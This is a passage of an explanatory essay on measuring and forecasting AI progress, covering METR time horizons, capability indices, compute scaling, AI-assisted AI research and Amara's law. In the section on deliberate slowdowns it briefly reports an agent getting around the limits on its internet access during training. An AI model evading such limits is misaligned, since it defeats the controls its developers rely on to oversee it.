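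He is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write new tests to distinguish between current models, and from 2024 they concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the new reasoning models. In his analysis of Epoch's data, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR similarly combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where the two sets meet. The acceleration that both measures show in 2024 could therefore come partly from the tests.

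Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the pattern would look the same if the newer benchmarks were sharper and the index had allowed for it correctly. A sudden change of pace is also harder to attribute to the choice of measure than a gentle curve, since a smooth change of axis cannot remove a sharp bend. A change in the tests at the same point could explain the bend, and the tests did change there. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between two independent measures would be. But a change in the tests that models reached in 2024 would not by itself explain the further speed-up that METR found at Anthropic after October 2025.

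### From scores to hours

METR's horizon is close to an exponential function of the ordinary score on METR's tasks, though it looks like a firmer measure because minutes have a true zero. The tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, or roughly 17 doublings. If they covered that range evenly, each doubling of the horizon would add about 6 percentage points to the score, which is what Lewis finds in the data.

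*How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy, without using any information about which tasks it had passed, and found the same exponential trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons calculated from overall success rates were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

The post concluded that fitting logistic curves produces the exponential almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves give the same trend. The employee attributed it instead to the tasks being spread roughly evenly over doublings of length and the models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. METR chose the spread of tasks when it designed the test, but the steady rise in scores is a finding about AI, and the horizon would have stalled if the scores had.

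Ho and colleagues' figures support Lewis's claim about the two charts. They found that a model's capability score C predicts its horizon in minutes fairly well through the formula

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5's 2.65 to about three hours, both within about a third of METR's first measurements. The leading models gained about 0.55 units of C a year, a steady gain that forms a straight line on the capability axis but multiplies the horizon by 7.6 every year.

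Lewis thinks it would be odd to treat the horizon as capability itself. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than double that of Claude Opus 4.5, so by this measure a single version update added more than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The measurements are uncertain, but any exponential eventually produces comparisons like this, since each doubling adds as much as everything before it.

He suggests that the exponential may come from people, because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. An AI system whose ability rises steadily would then complete exponentially longer tasks. He also allows that ability may really be growing exponentially and that human judgement compresses it, much as hearing compresses loudness. The data fit both descriptions, so the claims "AI capability is growing exponentially" and "AI capability is growing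 steadily" are compatible.

### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

On METR's logarithmic chart, a move from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian asked in October 2026 whether the two moves are equally hard for AI. They used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve:

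log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂t)

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, α the ability of the AI system and β a slope that all systems share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It cannot decrease, but its shape is otherwise estimated from the data.

The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A chart of horizons exaggerates the progress of systems that were crossing the flat range, mostly those of the GPT-4 era.

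Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on groups of related tasks that they had left out of the fitting. The curve and a more elaborate version of it both did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy scores. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

They do not dispute the exponential trend. METR calculates each horizon without using release dates, so the method cannot have built in steady growth over time. But when they rescaled and plotted the ability scores α from the more elaborate model, the result matched METR's chart almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a chart of ability with its axis labelled in minutes. They also warn that f could become flat or steep again for tasks longer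 than 30 hours. This matters for the much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026, where another tenfold rise might be unusually easy or unusually hard.

### What people can ask without a scale of capability

One reply is that people care about task length for its own sake. Despite its criticisms, *How to game the METR plot* considers length a better guide to automation than accuracy, and notes that labour laws often count hours. Rein says METR wanted a measure directly connected to real work. If the claim is only that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling, it describes a literal exponential and doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

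The reply works for task length but not for the labour that AI saves. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A person may have to step in half as often, but each failure will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Lewis adds that METR's studies of programmers found results from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats, while horizons rose from about one hour to five. Economic measures avoid the problem of defining capability, but they depend on how people use AI as well as on what it can do.

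Other questions can be answered without choosing a scale of capability. GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 on any scale that keeps scores in order, and the date on which an AI system first completes a given task is the same on every scale. METR considers the date at which the time horizon reaches one month of work, or 167 hours, one of its most important estimates, and its original trend put that date in 2030. A horizon of one working week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach one month by about the middle of 2027, at least for tasks with checkable answers. Such forecasts still assume that the trend will stay straight on a particular scale, but later results can test that assumption.

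Price and amount of computing each have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that the price of completing a particular task has halved, or that a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the computing. But Lewis cautions that a model trained with ten times as much effective computing is not necessarily ten times as capable.

If AI progress stopped completely, the curve would go flat on any scale, provided the tests still had room for higher scores. But stretching the upper part of the scale can make a slowdown look like steady progress. Critics who say that AI capability is bending into an S-curve therefore have to name and defend a scale, just as those who call it exponential do.

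## What drives AI progress, and what could slow it or speed it up?

Past data can't show where a curve will level off, so forecasters have to look at what is driving it. AI developers train models with more computing power each year, and they find algorithms and data that make better use of it. These inputs have grown exponentially. The argument for a slowdown is that this growth can't continue, and the argument for a speed-up is that AI systems now do part of the research.

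### Why steady gains need exponential inputs

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, the number of calculations that go into training the model:

loss = kC^(−0.05)

Here C is the training compute and k a constant. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that with such a small exponent, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. By the formula, even cutting the loss from 3.0 to 2.7 takes about eight times as much. The next cut of 0.3 multiplies the compute needed by more than ten, and the one after that by fourteen, so the three cuts together need about 1,250 times the original amount.

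Progress over time can still be rapid if developers can afford the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and each was clearly better. Ord also accepts that a small fall in loss may be very valuable to users. But a company has to keep multiplying its compute to maintain the same pace, much as chipmakers had to keep multiplying their research effort to sustain Moore's law.

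Better algorithms lower k but don't change the exponent. Ord uses Epoch AI's estimates that each year compute was growing fourfold and algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply "effective compute" by twelve each year, enough to cut the loss by 10% in about ten months. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the same cut would take almost two years, so progress would slow to less than half its former pace but would not reach a ceiling.

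### How fast the inputs are growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast each input grows. Its figures for compute and algorithms are close to Ord's.

| Input | Growth per year | Period or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4–5 times | Since 2010, with few reliable figures after 2024 |
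| World's AI computing capacity | 3.3 times | Doubles every seven months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times | Estimates range from 1.5 to 10 times |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3 times | 2023 to 2025 |
| AI companies' revenue | about 3 times | Anthropic is an outlier |

Spending and electricity use have to grow nearly as fast as computing capacity. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as it did for graphics processors until 2021, a company that multiplies its capacity by 3.3 each year has to multiply its spending by about 2.5. A company that spends $10 billion one year would spend about $1 trillion five years later. If chips also do 40% more calculations per unit of energy each year, their electricity use still more than doubles annually.

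In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether this growth could continue until 2030. It concluded that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by then, and that power and chip manufacturing were the tightest limits. Later work has focused more on money and delay. Epoch argued in 2025 that growth would slow because larger projects take longer to complete. OpenAI's spending plans of September 2025 give the clearest date for a slowdown, with its compute growing at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that.

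Capital could run short if AI does not raise incomes fast enough to pay for further investment, which Cunningham and colleagues call running "out of GDP". They also cite local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Demand from AI systems could also make computing ten times as expensive, according to an argument discussed in the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

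Data's contribution is harder to date because developers disclose little about their spending on data. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering existing text gives a one-off gain, but that companies may be able to keep producing material for the later stages of training, possibly with AI's help.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. But a shortage of power or money can stop growth without model capabilities flattening first. Contracts, construction schedules and financing are better places to look for signs of such a shortage.

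### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, based a forecast on OpenAI's plan. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute researchers have for experiments. Because compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates since 2019, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would also halve the horizon's growth.

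They checked one assumption by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms, so compute is the main difference between them. Ten times as much training compute gave a horizon nearly three times as long. The points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off among the largest models. Most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

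If compute kept growing at its old rate, the 50% horizon would reach one month in 2029, according to the forecast. Under OpenAI's plan, it would do so in 2033, four years later. The delay for the 80% horizon is seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the wait falls in the period of slower compute growth. If the levelling off among larger models is real, both delays would be longer.

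By November 2026, AI systems' time horizon was ahead of both paths. A trend that doubles every seven months and reaches one month in 2029 would reach one week no earlier than late 2027, about a year later than AI systems did. Compute growth doesn't seem to have sped up enough to explain this, although the recent figures are sparse. The strict link between compute and time horizons therefore looks wrong, and forecasters have to decide whether the cause of the faster growth will last.

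### A boost from reinforcement learning

Developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning with the reasoning models of 2024. In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this gave a boost they could not afford to repeat. By his reading of charts OpenAI had published, letting a model use 100 times as much computing while answering raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. OpenAI would have to increase reinforcement learning about 10,000-fold to get the same rise.

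OpenAI could make such increases because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of its training compute. The table follows Ord's reasoning, with the compute for a model's initial training on text set at 1.

| Compute for reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Total compared with previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
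| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord thought the leading companies were approaching the third row in late 2025. Beyond that point, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. At fourfold growth a year, another tenfold increase takes about twenty months. This would explain why the reasoning term in Ge and colleagues' model might follow its own S-curve.

Ord's rates come from a handful of charts, some with no numbers on the compute axis, and a more efficient training method would change those rates. METR's series kept rising quickly for a year after he wrote, but that doesn't yet refute him, because he has said he expects appreciable slowing only from 2027 onwards. Meanwhile, companies can raise scores by letting models compute for longer on each task. Users then pay for the extra computing every time, and charts of time horizons don't show that cost.

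### AI that does AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that until 2025 the company's staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots, whereas agents now write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report several of Anthropic's measures. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview said it made them roughly four times as productive. When Anthropic compared the model's research decisions with those of human researchers, the model did better 64% of the time.

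Spending has risen too. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

Code and spending measure activity, and more of either need not mean more discoveries. The survey figure depends on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Naam's complaint that AI curves overstate what agents achieve in a company's real research also applies here. But METR's review also criticizes Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research will speed up substantially before AI has fully automated it.

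Speeding up one stage of a project also makes the next stage the bottleneck. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If writing code takes half of a project's time, an AI system that did it instantly would only double the project's speed.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

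return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a proportionally larger one. If it is below 1, the process gradually stops unless people keep adding inputs.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year. They set the last quantity at 6.5 because multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 has come with a rise of about 6.5 points on the ECI. The product therefore passes 1 when one more ECI point raises research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the product to pass 1, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

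Cunningham and colleagues assess how close companies are to a self-sustaining loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and gave engineers no clear benefit. Even if productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff said, that is only about 9% per point, and the researchers consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. The researchers conclude that the loop is strengthening but not yet self-sustaining.

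The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table of inputs, and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. Such growth may well have happened, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

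Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips. In this model, feedback at 60% of the threshold would eventually make algorithms improve at least two and a half times as fast as they would without it. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that can't yet sustain itself.

The loop might also weaken as AI improves. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare research agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit, which leaves the harder improvements to people. Many past algorithmic improvements helped more in large training runs, so new algorithms may help little until companies have enough compute to use them at scale. Agents may also improve more at optimizing code, where a computer can check the result, than at the work most businesses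 need. AI research would then accelerate while its economic effect lagged.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds the existing evidence insufficient to forecast how automated research will develop.

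*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that self-sustaining acceleration would send capabilities towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrank rapidly towards zero. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many cycles fit into two years. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, at most twelve cycles fit into a year, however capable the models become. Growth could then still be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite by any fixed date.

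### A bend that people choose

Companies and governments can also slow AI on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI announced it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training, the company said it would pause tool-using training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

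The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable international way to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Clark's newsletter describes a statement by about 1,337 employees of AI companies asking the American government to help them pace progress.

A short pause in AI development hardly changes the curve. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause leaves them about 8% shorter than they would have been, while a six-month pause leaves them at about a third of the length. A plateau caused by a pause would not be evidence of a technical ceiling, and growth could resume quickly afterwards, especially if companies had kept building data centres in the meantime.

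## What is Amara's law, and is it true?

Amara's law is that people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Either half could be true without the other.

### Who said it first?

Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an engineer and for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization in California. Boing Boing's obituary, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), gives his saying in its usual wording but cites no source. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* dates it to 1978, also without naming a document. In a 2017 newspaper column, *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, the writer Matt Ridley said it was unclear when Amara said it. Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, told Ridley that the saying probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo was sure that he had written it in his own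 journals in the mid-1980s, but he never published them.

The idea was in print by 1965. In *Libraries of the Future*, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider cited a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Licklider evidently thought he was repeating someone else, and Saffo told Ridley that vaguer forms of the observation go back to the early 1900s. According to the quotation site WIST (2023), Bill Gates included a variant in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, with two years as the short run and ten as the long.

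Amara had been credited with the saying by August 2000, when members of an internet mailing list tried to trace it. One of them supplied an excerpt that gave the saying in today's wording and credited Amara. Jones (2000) suspected that it came from Arthur C. Clarke but could not find the passage. In *Amara's law*, Atkins (2001) passed on an email from an institute staff member, who credited Amara and added that colleagues disagreed about the exact words.

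The differences in wording affect how easily the idea can be tested. Licklider's maxim is about what people can achieve, and a reader can check it after ten years. Amara's version is about a technology's effects and gives no number of years, so nobody can say when the long run has arrived. Saffo told Ridley that Amara considered it an observation and was uncomfortable when people called it his law.

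### When the law follows from arithmetic

The earlier comparison of steady additions with doubling set no ceiling on growth. To see how a ceiling changes the comparison, suppose people expect a technology's effect to grow by 10 units a year, while the real effect starts at 1 unit and at first doubles every year. The table compares the forecast with three versions of what happens next.

| Year | Forecast | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
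|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 80 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 20 | 200 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 100 |

In all three versions, the forecast for year 3 is about four times too high. By year 10 it is ten times too low if growth stays exponential, and five times too low if the ceiling is 1,000. With a ceiling of 100, the real effect never catches up with the forecast, so the second half of the law fails. With a ceiling of 110, it would overtake the forecast for only about a year.

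An S-curve also limits how long the second half of the law can stay true. If people kept adding 10 units a year to their forecast, it would pass the ceiling of 1,000 in year 100, and they would again be expecting too much.

People often expect a quick change to some new level rather than steady additions. An S-curve falls short of that expectation at first, but will exceed it later, as Amara's law requires, only if its ceiling is higher than the level people expected. The shape of an S-curve doesn't guarantee that.

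The first half also has a condition, because people overestimate the short-run effect only if they begin with high hopes. Someone who expected the effect to grow by 1 unit a year, to 1 in year 1 and 2 in year 2, would be too low from the start, because the real effect would be 2 and then 4.

The table compares reality with one forecast that never changes. People who cite the law often mean instead that the public is excited at first, becomes disappointed, and then expects too little. Crick (2015), in *Amara's Law*, illustrates this second reading with the hype cycle, a diagram that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. Expectations in the diagram climb to a peak, sink into a "trough of disillusionment" and recover as people learn what the technology is good for. Long-range forecasts made at the start can test the fixed-forecast reading, but testing the hype-cycle reading requires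 forecasts made during the slump.

### Overlooked friction and slow adaptation

Arithmetic doesn't explain why people would make both mistakes. The economist Shane Greenstein offers an explanation in Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (June 2026). Engineers develop a product under controlled conditions, for users they have to imagine. The organizations that might buy it are made up of departments with their own budgets and priorities. Even a clearly better product has to get past purchasing rules, compatibility checks and staff who prefer their existing routines. Greenstein calls these obstacles friction and thinks early forecasts go wrong because they leave it out.

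One of his examples is VideaHealth, which makes software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but they bought the product because it marked the X-rays with coloured overlays they could show to patients. Many patients diagnosed with a cavity never return for the filling, and the overlays helped persuade them to come back. The company learned this only by working with dentists.

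Greenstein traces the long-run error to a different cause. Once a technology is on sale, thousands of firms experiment with it, copy one another's successes and build things that make it more useful. The MP3 format made music files small enough to send over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there was no legal way to sell them at scale. Revenues were falling and the industry was in court, so an observer could reasonably have called digital music overrated. Firms and standards bodies later worked out licences, payment systems and then subscriptions, and streaming changed how people find and pay for music. Greenstein argues that nobody could have designed that outcome in advance, because no one person or firm had the necessary knowledge.

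The account of friction is convincing and agrees with what Brooks saw in factories. The second part is weaker support for the law. It explains why the long run is hard to predict, but an unpredictable outcome can be smaller or larger than people expected. Even digital music is a mixed case, because it changed listening habits completely, yet American record revenue, adjusted for inflation, is still well below its 1999 peak.

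Purchasing rules and staff routines slow the use of a technology, but they have little influence on how well it performs in a laboratory. If friction is the main cause of early overestimates, we should expect people to overestimate the effects of AI more than its capabilities. Greenstein doesn't draw this conclusion, but it also follows from his explanation.

### How long is the short run?

Ridley tried to supply the time spans that Amara's law leaves out. He suggested that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years and too little over its first twenty, and that their expectations are about right at fifteen.

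Ridley's own examples don't agree on when expectations for a technology are about right. He counts the internet from 1984, when William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* described a world of linked computers. Fifteen years later, when expectations should have been about right, the dotcom bubble was close to bursting, and Ridley says the vision then looked overrated. Richard Trevithick built a steam locomotive in 1802, and people had largely lost interest by 1814, but the first intercity railway to rely on locomotives did not open until 1830. Ridley says electric motors and light bulbs were ready by 1885 but began to transform factories only in the early decades of the next century.

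Each of these figures also depends on the starting date. Ridley notes that rudimentary neural networks existed in the 1960s. If their short run began then, it ended decades ago, but if it began with their successes of 2012, the fifteenth year is 2027.

The columnist did find good evidence that people can be too pessimistic during a slump. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. But one famous mistake can't show how often pessimists are wrong, because people rarely quote correct dismissals of failed technologies twenty years later.

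### What happened to other technologies

Writers usually illustrate Amara's law with GPS, electricity or the internet, all of which succeeded. Crick's 2015 examples of artificial intelligence, virtual reality, autonomous vehicles and blockchain are a slightly fairer sample, because he named them before knowing how they would turn out. Eleven years later, artificial intelligence has far exceeded most expectations of the time and autonomous vehicles are finally spreading. Virtual reality remains a niche product, and blockchain has few large uses outside cryptocurrency. A reader of Crick's post added controlled nuclear fusion, which was "still 30 years away". A defender of the law can always reply that the long run has not yet come for virtual reality, blockchain and fusion.

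Studies of the hype cycle give larger samples. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies on Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies. Only a handful had gone through the whole cycle in roughly the expected order, and about 50 had appeared in only one year. The Economist estimated in 2024 that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement, disappointment and then wide use. It also found that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that patterns of hype vary a great deal.

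These figures support the first half of the law, but only for technologies that disappointed people, so they are weak evidence about technologies in general. They count against the second half. By the Economist's estimate, a technology that has just fallen out of favour is somewhat less likely than not to recover.

Old forecasts are a more direct test. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight reviewers graded the list and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The funder Coefficient Giving considers Albright's method reasonable. Independent grading matters because futurists give themselves higher marks. The futurist Andy Hines reports a score of about 67% for himself and his colleagues, and says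 Kurzweil claimed 78%.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than half in every other field, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018). Albright attributes such successes to long-running trends in the underlying technology, in which falling costs let more people experiment. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same book, lists some of the failed forecasts, including artificial moons to light cities and undersea colonies. Automated grocery stores became feasible, but he thought customers didn't want them. He writes that someone projecting the pace of change from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

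For most fields, then, these forecasts were too high even after 33 years, the opposite of what Amara's law predicts for the long run. But checking a list of expected innovations is a one-sided test, because reviewers can mark an item as late or absent but can't count the inventions that the forecasters never imagined, which may have the greatest effects.

The military study also reports work by Fye and colleagues (2013), who graded forecasts that gave a year for a particular event.

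| How far ahead | Successful forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1–10 years | 38–39% |
| 11 years or more | 14% |

This decline shows only that distant events are harder to date, though people sometimes treat it as support for Amara's law. To test the law, a researcher would have to record whether each failed forecast was too early or too late, and check whether the balance changes as the forecast period gets longer. Farmer and Lafond recorded the direction of errors in their cost forecasts, which again slightly overestimated progress in the long run.

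Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, comes closest to testing predictions about effects separately. He compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists did no better in their own fields than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical change itself. This supports Amara's decision to single out effects, but it doesn't show whether people expected too much or too little.

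### Driverless cars and radiologists

Driverless cars illustrate the law's first half. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Many people also thought truck drivers were about to lose their jobs. Cognitive World's *Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Brooks attached dates to his own, slower predictions to counter such expectations.

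Brin's forecast was off by only about three years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Musk's was much worse. Tesla did not carry its first paying robotaxi passengers until 2025, in a small part of Austin and with an employee in each car. The expected effects on jobs are even later. The United States had more heavy-truck drivers in 2024 than in 2016. By early 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week, roughly 0.2 per cent of Uber's worldwide total. Brooks maintained at the start of 2025 that the world was not on the verge of replacing human drivers (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

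Ridley made his own forecast in 2017. He expected reports in about ten years that driverless cars had fallen short, with more drivers at work than ever, and expected the cars to be everywhere ten years after that. The disappointment came early, as Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. By then Waymo was expanding quickly, well before Ridley expected the slump. The order of events fits his forecast so far, but its second half isn't due until about 2037.

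Radiology is the other standard case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, and plan and supervise examinations. Most approved AI products look for one or a few conditions, and they often do worse at hospitals other than the one where developers trained them. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong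 about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton has a point about individual tasks. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI and did 44% fewer readings. But radiologists can still be in short supply when AI saves a lot of labour on one task, especially if doctors order more scans. Hinton overestimated how quickly better image analysis would reduce the need for radiologists, and underestimated how much a system would have to learn to match them across all the images they read.

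Both cases are famous because the forecasts failed, so they can't show that most forecasts about AI's effects are too high. A forecast about software is a partial counterexample. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later it was writing a little over 80% of the code at Anthropic, by the company's count. The forecast was too early by months, not by the decades that the law's supporters usually have in mind.

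### Forecasts of AI capability

For AI's first fifty years, experts overestimated what AI would be able to do as well as its effects. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'.

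Since about 2021, panels of forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. That year, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks by June 2022. For MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected about 13%, and the best model scored 50%. They also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of recognizing distorted images.

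In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions). The institute later graded their answers about three benchmarks and about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and specialists in AI about 25%. The typical superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the typical specialist in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025.

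The forecasters underestimated AI progress in the short run, which contradicts the first half of Amara's law for capability. The evidence is narrower than four questions suggest, because all four depended on the same wave of language models and the tournament ended just before ChatGPT appeared. The forecasters may have made one mistake that affected every answer. They also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

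AI researchers have moved their expectations in the same direction. In a 2022 survey, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the organizers repeated the survey a year later with 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047. The 13-year shift suggests that recent progress was faster than the researchers had expected, but it doesn't show that the new date is right.

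### Effects but not capability?

These results suggest that people now overestimate AI's short-run effects and underestimate its capabilities, which would be a simple revision of Amara's law. This would fit Greenstein's account, since friction slows the use of AI. It would also explain how driverless-car enthusiasts could expect too much while benchmark forecasters expected too little.

The comparison is seriously flawed because different people made the forecasts. Brin, Musk and Hinton were building the technology or had spent their careers on it, and they spoke in public without giving probabilities. The panels included many outsiders who were trying to score well. Perhaps enthusiasts expect too much and cautious forecasters too little, whatever the subject. A proper test would have the same people forecast both capability and effects.

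A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, came close to testing Amara's law. At the end of 2024 it asked several hundred people to forecast benchmark scores and the revenue of leading AI companies for the end of 2025. The typical participant was fairly accurate about the benchmarks but underestimated revenue, forecasting about $16 billion a year when the companies reached about $30 billion. Revenue is a better measure of how much AI is used than of its effect on output or jobs, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a rule that people always expect AI to be used sooner than it is.

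The first half of the law is therefore a fair description of predictions that AI would soon replace whole occupations. It does not describe recent forecasts of benchmark scores well, and the evidence on AI use is mixed. The second half remains untested for economic effects because current systems are only a few years old. Electricity took decades to raise factory productivity, and economists disagree about whether AI will follow the same course.

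Whether people turn out to have underestimated AI in the long run will also depend on whose expectations count. Krugman predicted that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had, a forecast it could easily exceed. But AI could hardly exceed the expectations of someone who already thinks it will do all human work within a few decades.

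## Why might large productivity gains arrive late?

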